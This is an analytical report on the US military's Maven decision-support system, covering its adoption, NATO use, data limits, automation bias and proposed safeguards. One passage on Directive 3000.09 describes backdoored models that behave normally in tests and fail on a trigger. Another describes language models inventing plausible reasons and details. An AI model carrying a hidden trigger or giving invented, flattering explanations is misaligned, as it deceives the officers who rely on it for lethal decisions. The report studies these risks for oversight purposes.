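By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that direct American operations around the world, had licences for Maven. The system had 20,000 active users in 2025. CSIS estimates that the number later reached roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. Licences and user accounts don't show how much a headquarters relies on the software.

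Maven now also has language models. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary English, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of marked objects. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of the programme, told Manson that this made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, those gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but CSIS cites no test confirming this.

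When Probasco wrote in 2024, the corps's version had no guaranteed long-term funding, and she urged the Pentagon to give companies a clearer commitment. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", an approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He also moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Offices across the department faced a tight timetable for the change, according to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

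Maven's permanent status addresses one of Probasco's concerns but could create another problem. Contractors had told her they liked working outside the usual programme offices. Companies will have steadier income, but soldiers may wait longer for changes if Maven's new managers bring back fixed requirements and slow approvals.

Maven has also already departed from her lesson about competition among suppliers. The corps had made suppliers of computer vision, cloud services and user interfaces compete, but Maven's language functions depended on a single company, Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of its model, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove the model from their Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded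 on one vendor" and said it could not easily switch to other models on classified networks.

### Why data is harder than software

In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco ask where else the military might make savings like those in the corps's targeting cell. They start with ammunition, because guns that fire faster run out sooner. Maven already holds current and planned targets, so it can help forecast how many shells each unit will need. To draft a supply order, it would also need data on what each unit has left, what the depots hold and which trucks are free. To plan deliveries, it would need a live map of usable and dangerous roads. Parcel companies already solve much of this scheduling problem, but their routes are not under fire.

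Their other case is air strike planning, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Planners have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, refuelling and radio frequencies. They do much of the early work in Excel and PowerPoint, and different headquarters end up with different versions. A mistake at this stage can put civilians or friendly troops at risk. A faster method exists for urgent targets, but it relies on a few aircraft held in reserve. During the 2003 Iraq war, one of the two authors saw how frustrated General Tommy Franks was that he could not quickly move a few dozen planned targets to the top of the list.

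Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that writing the software would be easier than getting the data. Individual units keep much of it in slides or in spreadsheets of their own design. Software can read these files only if their owners share them, and can combine them reliably only if the meaning of each column is specified. They therefore want the Chief Digital and AI Office to remove these barriers, using the authority it received in January 2026, and to send data specialists to the combatant commands.

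The argument about access is persuasive because it is based on how staffs work now. The expected savings are more speculative, since neither of the proposed tools exists. Access also may not be enough, because the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software that combines them could produce an ammunition order that looks sound but is based on the wrong numbers.

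Ukraine's defence AI chief, Danylo Tsvok, has a similar view of what matters. He expects the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data and interprets it better, Hunder reported in June 2026.

### Sharing the system with allies

Sharing data between countries is even harder. In CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026), Probasco, Mayo and Kahn say they think software such as Maven could help allies build a common picture of the battlefield, choose targets together, decide which secrets to release and translate between languages. Officers currently use "enormous spreadsheets" to track each country's limits on what its forces may do, and software could check a plan against those limits much faster.

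The report's executive summary cites the Gulf War and the 2026 operation against Iran as examples of coalition warfare but does not mention Ukraine. Its main example of adoption is NATO. The alliance's operational headquarters committed to Maven in April 2025 and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Security approval, which can take 18 months on American networks, took six months for an initial version and a year in full. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

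The software was approved quickly, but what NATO members may put into it is still unsettled. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn regard political and bureaucratic limits as the main obstacles, and evidence from NATO supports this view. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, Wentling (2026) quotes a NATO official as saying in May that the 32 members still shared commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

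Others have drawn lessons for coalitions more directly from Ukraine. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* describes a December 2025 panel in Sydney where Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the charity Dignitas Ukraine, said that procedures now have to be constantly adjustable. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official, wanted developers closer to the people who use their software. His advice resembles what Probasco drew from the 18th Airborne Corps, though he drew his from watching a different war effort.

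Mayo, Probasco and Kahn have since suggested in CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026) that Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand learn from NATO's rapid adoption. The comparison is limited because those four countries have no shared headquarters like NATO's that could choose one system for common use.

Allies are also increasingly concerned about depending on American suppliers. *Coalition Operations* describes a political backlash against deals with companies such as Palantir, made worse by the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and by doubts about American support. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European members must be able to use military AI without the United States. National systems would reduce that dependence, but without common data standards they could recreate the incompatible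 networks that NATO bought Maven to overcome.

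## Rules and training for responsible use

Probasco wants the US military to make wider use of software like Maven, but she has also written at length about when officers should distrust it. She, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner set out conditions for using decision support systems in the 2024 paper *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* and expanded them in the 2025 brief *AI for Military Decision-Making*. The 2024 title refers to Croesus, king of Lydia, who destroyed his own empire by attacking Persia after an oracle told him he would destroy a great one.

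### Ten ways a system can mislead its users

In the brief, Probasco and colleagues describe ten risks. Four concern what a system is fit to do, and the most concrete example is a model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It might not work over Orenburg in Russia or Liers in Germany, where the landscape looks different, and a commander who doesn't know this could send people to the wrong streets. Probasco and colleagues want each system tested under varied conditions, and users told where it does well and badly.

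Forecasts can mislead too. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys well-understood physics, but an attack or an uprising is harder to predict because it depends on people's decisions. A commander who trusts both forecasts equally may move troops to meet an attack that never comes. The brief therefore recommends extra scrutiny of forecasts that don't rest on physical laws and directly relevant data. In the 2024 paper, Probasco and colleagues also suggest that instead of displaying "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", the system could report that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. An officer could then ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the current one.

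Chatbots are risky because they will attempt almost any task. An intelligence officer who knows the region can catch an invented detail in a chatbot's summary, but a senior commander without that knowledge may act on it. The proposed remedy is clear guidelines on use, backed by software limits. The last of the four risks is uncertainty that no system can remove. A thousand flips can show that a coin is fair, but nobody can use them to predict the next flip. Human judgement is the only safeguard against this risk, because a commander who expects certainty about the enemy's next move will trust the software too much.

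Three more risks come from data:

- **Quality.** People's opinions show only indirectly, in what they say and do. Simulated data can fill gaps for missiles and tanks, but it may not help where nobody understands the mechanism, as with most political questions. Forecasts built on such data deserve scepticism.
- **Skew.** A unit with a bad radio link may vanish from the map while one busy sensor fills it with reports, so a commander may send forces to where the sensors are and not to where the enemy is. Users need to know about the skew.
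- **Scarcity.** There have been a few hundred uprisings at most to learn from, and armies hide their rarest weapons. A model with so few examples may miss what matters, and here the brief prefers traditional intelligence analysis.

The remaining three arise between the software and its users. Language models can invent reasons for a recommendation that match what the user expects, and research cited in the brief found that such explanations make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Probasco and her co-authors advise caution with anything a language model produces. Individual users also have their own biases, which training should teach them to recognise. Organisations can also go wrong, for example by cutting staff because the software is fast and leaving too few people to check it. The brief recommends matching the pace of decisions to the risk and to the quality of the checks. Its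 example is the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a ship's last-ditch defensive gun. It can fire by itself, but crews enable that mode only under strict conditions.

Five general safeguards apply across these risks:

1. Commanders decide when, where and for what a unit may use the system, and withdraw permission when conditions change.
2. Operators train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal decisions take an examination.
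3. Leaders regularly certify that a unit can use the system properly, drawing on logged data about its performance.
4. Each unit has a Responsible AI officer, comparable to a weapons safety officer, whom operators can ask for advice.
5. That officer records errors and harm in a central repository, and the military considers publishing some of the reports.

All five recommendations concern people and organisations because Probasco and her co-authors see humans as the last line of defence. But the recommendations set no minimum accuracy, review time or staffing level, so a commander under pressure could nominally follow all five and still approve targets too quickly.

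### Software that moves from summer to winter

Neither paper works through a case from Ukraine, but a hypothetical one shows how the risks combine. Suppose developers train a model to find howitzers in summer drone images of southern Ukraine. Of 1,000 vehicle-sized objects, 100 are howitzers. The model marks 90 of them and wrongly marks 18 of the other 900 objects, or 2 percent. Because 83 percent of its 108 marks are correct, analysts learn to trust them.

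The brigade then takes the software north in January, where snow hides outlines and changes the contrast. The model now finds 60 of the 100 howitzers and wrongly marks 90 of the 900 other objects, so only 40 percent of its 150 boxes are right. Because the screen shows more boxes than before, the model may even seem to be finding more targets. An analyst who still accepts boxes out of habit passes 90 false targets up the chain of command, and nobody looks for the 40 howitzers the model missed.

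Even without snow, the model's boxes can become less reliable. If the brigade moves in summer to a quiet sector with 10 howitzers among 1,000 objects, the same model with the same error rates marks 9 howitzers and about 20 other things, so fewer than a third of its boxes are right.

A commander who applied the first safeguard would suspend the summer permission on arrival and ask for a test. Checking 100 boxes by hand would easily reveal a fall from 83 to 40 percent, but not the howitzers the model missed. Someone also has to search a sample of images without the model's help. Machine-learning algorithms in general identify patterns reliably only in conditions consistent with those of their training, according to the Modern War Institute (2026).

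### Patriot and Aegis

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, can persist even when other information contradicts the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it erodes a user's ability to control a system, so a person can be formally in charge but have little influence on what happens.

Their military case compares two American air-defence systems from the 1980s, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both have a mode that operators can turn on to engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically. The Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained its crews to trust it, while the Navy gave its sailors more direct control over Aegis. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts Patriot's attacks on friendly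 aircraft among the most tragic consequences of automation bias.

According to CSET's summary of *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, organisations can use the same technology differently, and their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed and accidents can still happen. Such an accident happened in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, so trusting the machine more would have helped. The Navy later studied how stress affects such decisions.

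The comparison is good evidence that an organisation's habits matter, but it can't show how much. Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles that left them very little time to react, and ships face different threats than land batteries do. Some of the difference in how the two services used automation may therefore have been a reasonable response to different jobs.

### When human approval adds little

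The value of the human approval that Maven requires depends on what the person can check in the time available. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, cites reports that Israeli analysts spent an average of 20 seconds on each person recommended by Lavender, a system that scored Palestinian men as possible militants, and used the time largely to confirm that the target was male. Twenty seconds is too short to check whether the intelligence behind the score is sound or who else is in the building. A parallel system, Gospel, produced 200 recommendations in under two weeks, more than a hundred times the rate of officers, who might once have produced 50 in a year.

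In 2024, Probasco and her co-authors cited Lavender and Gospel as an example of organisational bias. According to the reports they cite, analysts checked the output extensively before October 2023. Afterwards, the analysts remained but the policy they worked under changed, and one account said, "we put everything into automated systems." The 2025 brief instead uses the Navy's gun to discuss organisational bias and mentions Lavender only in an appendix.

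Incentives can weaken judgement even when there is time. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. An operator who correctly agrees with the machine pleases everyone, but correctly overruling it has no visible result. Armies find it easier to count missed targets than strikes that someone rightly stopped, though Hoskins goes too far if he means that nobody ever overrules a machine.

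Probasco's counterexample is the 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers learned to switch off failing algorithms. They had seen the failures in repeated exercises and could turn off one model without losing the rest of Maven. But the 2025 brief warns that operators cannot always see when a model is getting worse. The soldiers were also practising, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do when tired and under fire.

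Some evidence suggests that training helps. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. But a short course may not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Job experience does not guarantee protection either. A 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that automation had not flagged. This evidence supports Probasco's call for practice as well as classroom teaching, and for repeated certification.

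### AI as a coach or an enforcer

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, ask whether a machine might sometimes restrain people, rather than the other way round. They start from the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese, mostly women, children and old men. Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and the villagers and told his crew to shoot if the soldiers fired on them. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in Thompson's place that recognises civilians and warns the troops by text or voice.

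They call an AI system a tool if it has little freedom to weigh one goal against another. An alarm clock that rings is a tool, but one that recommends finding a job with a later start is a coach. The imagined drone would be a coach because it would weigh destroying the enemy against protecting civilians. It would become an enforcer if soldiers could no longer ignore it, most obviously if it threatened to shoot. A drone that reports disobedience to headquarters falls between a coach and an enforcer, because soldiers could still ignore it but would face consequences. A Ukrainian drone with last-mile guidance is a tool by these definitions, because the pilot has already chosen the goal.

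Probasco and Jang say they are not arguing for giving AI more authority. They also set aside the limits of current technology, but automation bias would also matter here, because soldiers who got used to the drone's warnings might take its silence as proof that a house was empty. A commander could reduce that danger by letting the drone tell soldiers to stop but never tell them it is safe to fire, and by training them to draw no conclusion from its silence. An armed enforcer would be harder to make safe, because its mistakes could kill the soldiers or the civilians it was there to protect.

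The essay does not base its argument on evidence from Ukraine. It mentions Russia only to suggest that senior officers there, as in China, might use such systems to avoid relying on junior soldiers whose training or judgement they doubt.

### Losing the skill to disagree

In August 2026 Probasco returned to the subject of human judgement in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*. According to CSET's notice, the essay examines how growing use of AI affects military decisions and judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. It focuses on the US military, not Ukraine.

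Another concern is that analysts could lose the skill to spot the false howitzer even when they look carefully. This differs from automation bias, in which they have the skill but don't look hard enough. Some evidence comes from medicine. Scientific American describes a study of specialists who used an AI tool during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without the tool was 22.4 percent. The comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in patients, and colonoscopy is different work from military targeting, but the drop occurred within months among experienced doctors.

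If something similar happens in headquarters, it undermines Probasco's safeguards, which rely on people who can tell when the software is wrong. A targeting cell of 20 also trains fewer analysts than one of 2,000. The present staff learned to read images before Maven did much of it for them, but their successors may not learn to. Regular exercises with the AI turned off would preserve some of the skill and measure how much remained, but would use up some of the time the software saves.

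### Does Directive 3000.09 need to change?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require such safeguards rather than leave them to good practice. They propose extending Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support systems, which it currently does not. The extended directive would name one person accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and make legal review mandatory. They agree with Probasco that training is valuable and want more of it, but they don't think it is enough.

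Their best evidence concerns faults that no operator could see. In experiments, researchers have tampered with models so that they behave normally in tests and fail when a particular trigger appears. An examination can't teach a soldier to notice that. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more broadly that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, much earlier than Probasco's certification, which applies to the unit that uses the software.

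Neither of her papers on decision support answers this objection or proposes extending the directive. Probasco and her co-authors offer their advice as a simple guide alongside the Pentagon's longer guidance. They call technical safeguards important but focus on what people can do.

The objection is persuasive about hidden faults and enforcement, since a commander can ignore advice more easily than a directive. But a rule requiring careful target review has the same weakness as human approval unless it also sets a minimum time or staffing level. At the Army's hoped-for pace of 1,000 decisions an hour, a small cell could not review carefully at every stage. The 18th Airborne Corps needed both design and training. Its software let soldiers switch off a failing algorithm, and they had learned through practice when to do so. The Pentagon could write such design requirements into contracts and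 the training into unit certification.

Limits set by suppliers leave a similar gap. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on guardrails against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The weapons guardrail would not have covered ordinary use of Maven, because a system in which an officer approves every strike is not fully autonomous. CNAS (2026) likewise says the dangers of military AI go beyond autonomous weapons. According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), Anthropic also worried that untrained users could not evaluate its models' output and that it could not see how the military used them. A supplier can refuse service, as Musk did with Starlink in Crimea, but it can't check how carefully an officer reads a list of targets.

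### Can a country at war wait for rules?

UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet, reported in August 2026 that some people see the ethics debate as a peacetime luxury. Hoskins, though sceptical about human control, said that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". On this view, if certifying software takes a month, Russian forces will kill people in that month whom the software might have saved.

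Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier, ten drones with no link to an operator flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, programmed to attack whatever they detected. People who later inspected the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only evidence for the episode. Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages, so the government still accepts some rules even when survival is at stake. But it has no official broader policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons.

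Probasco's papers on decision support do not address this objection either. She wrote their safeguards for a military with time to train between wars, but some could still work in Ukraine. The brief lets commanders accept more risk in extreme situations, provided they can reverse the decision, and the same reasoning applies to the Navy's gun. A brigade that is losing people every week would find it much harder to hold formal examinations and keep a specialist officer in every unit.

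Some checks also help an army fight. An army that fires shells at something mistaken for a howitzer has fewer left for real ones, and soldiers who misidentify a drone may shoot down their own. Human mistakes caused the friendly fire that Probasco heard about in Warsaw, but software that made the same mistakes faster would harm Ukraine more. Recording when a model misidentifies a target, and switching the model off until someone fixes it, would fit into the feedback that pilots already give drone makers and would not have to wait for a directive.
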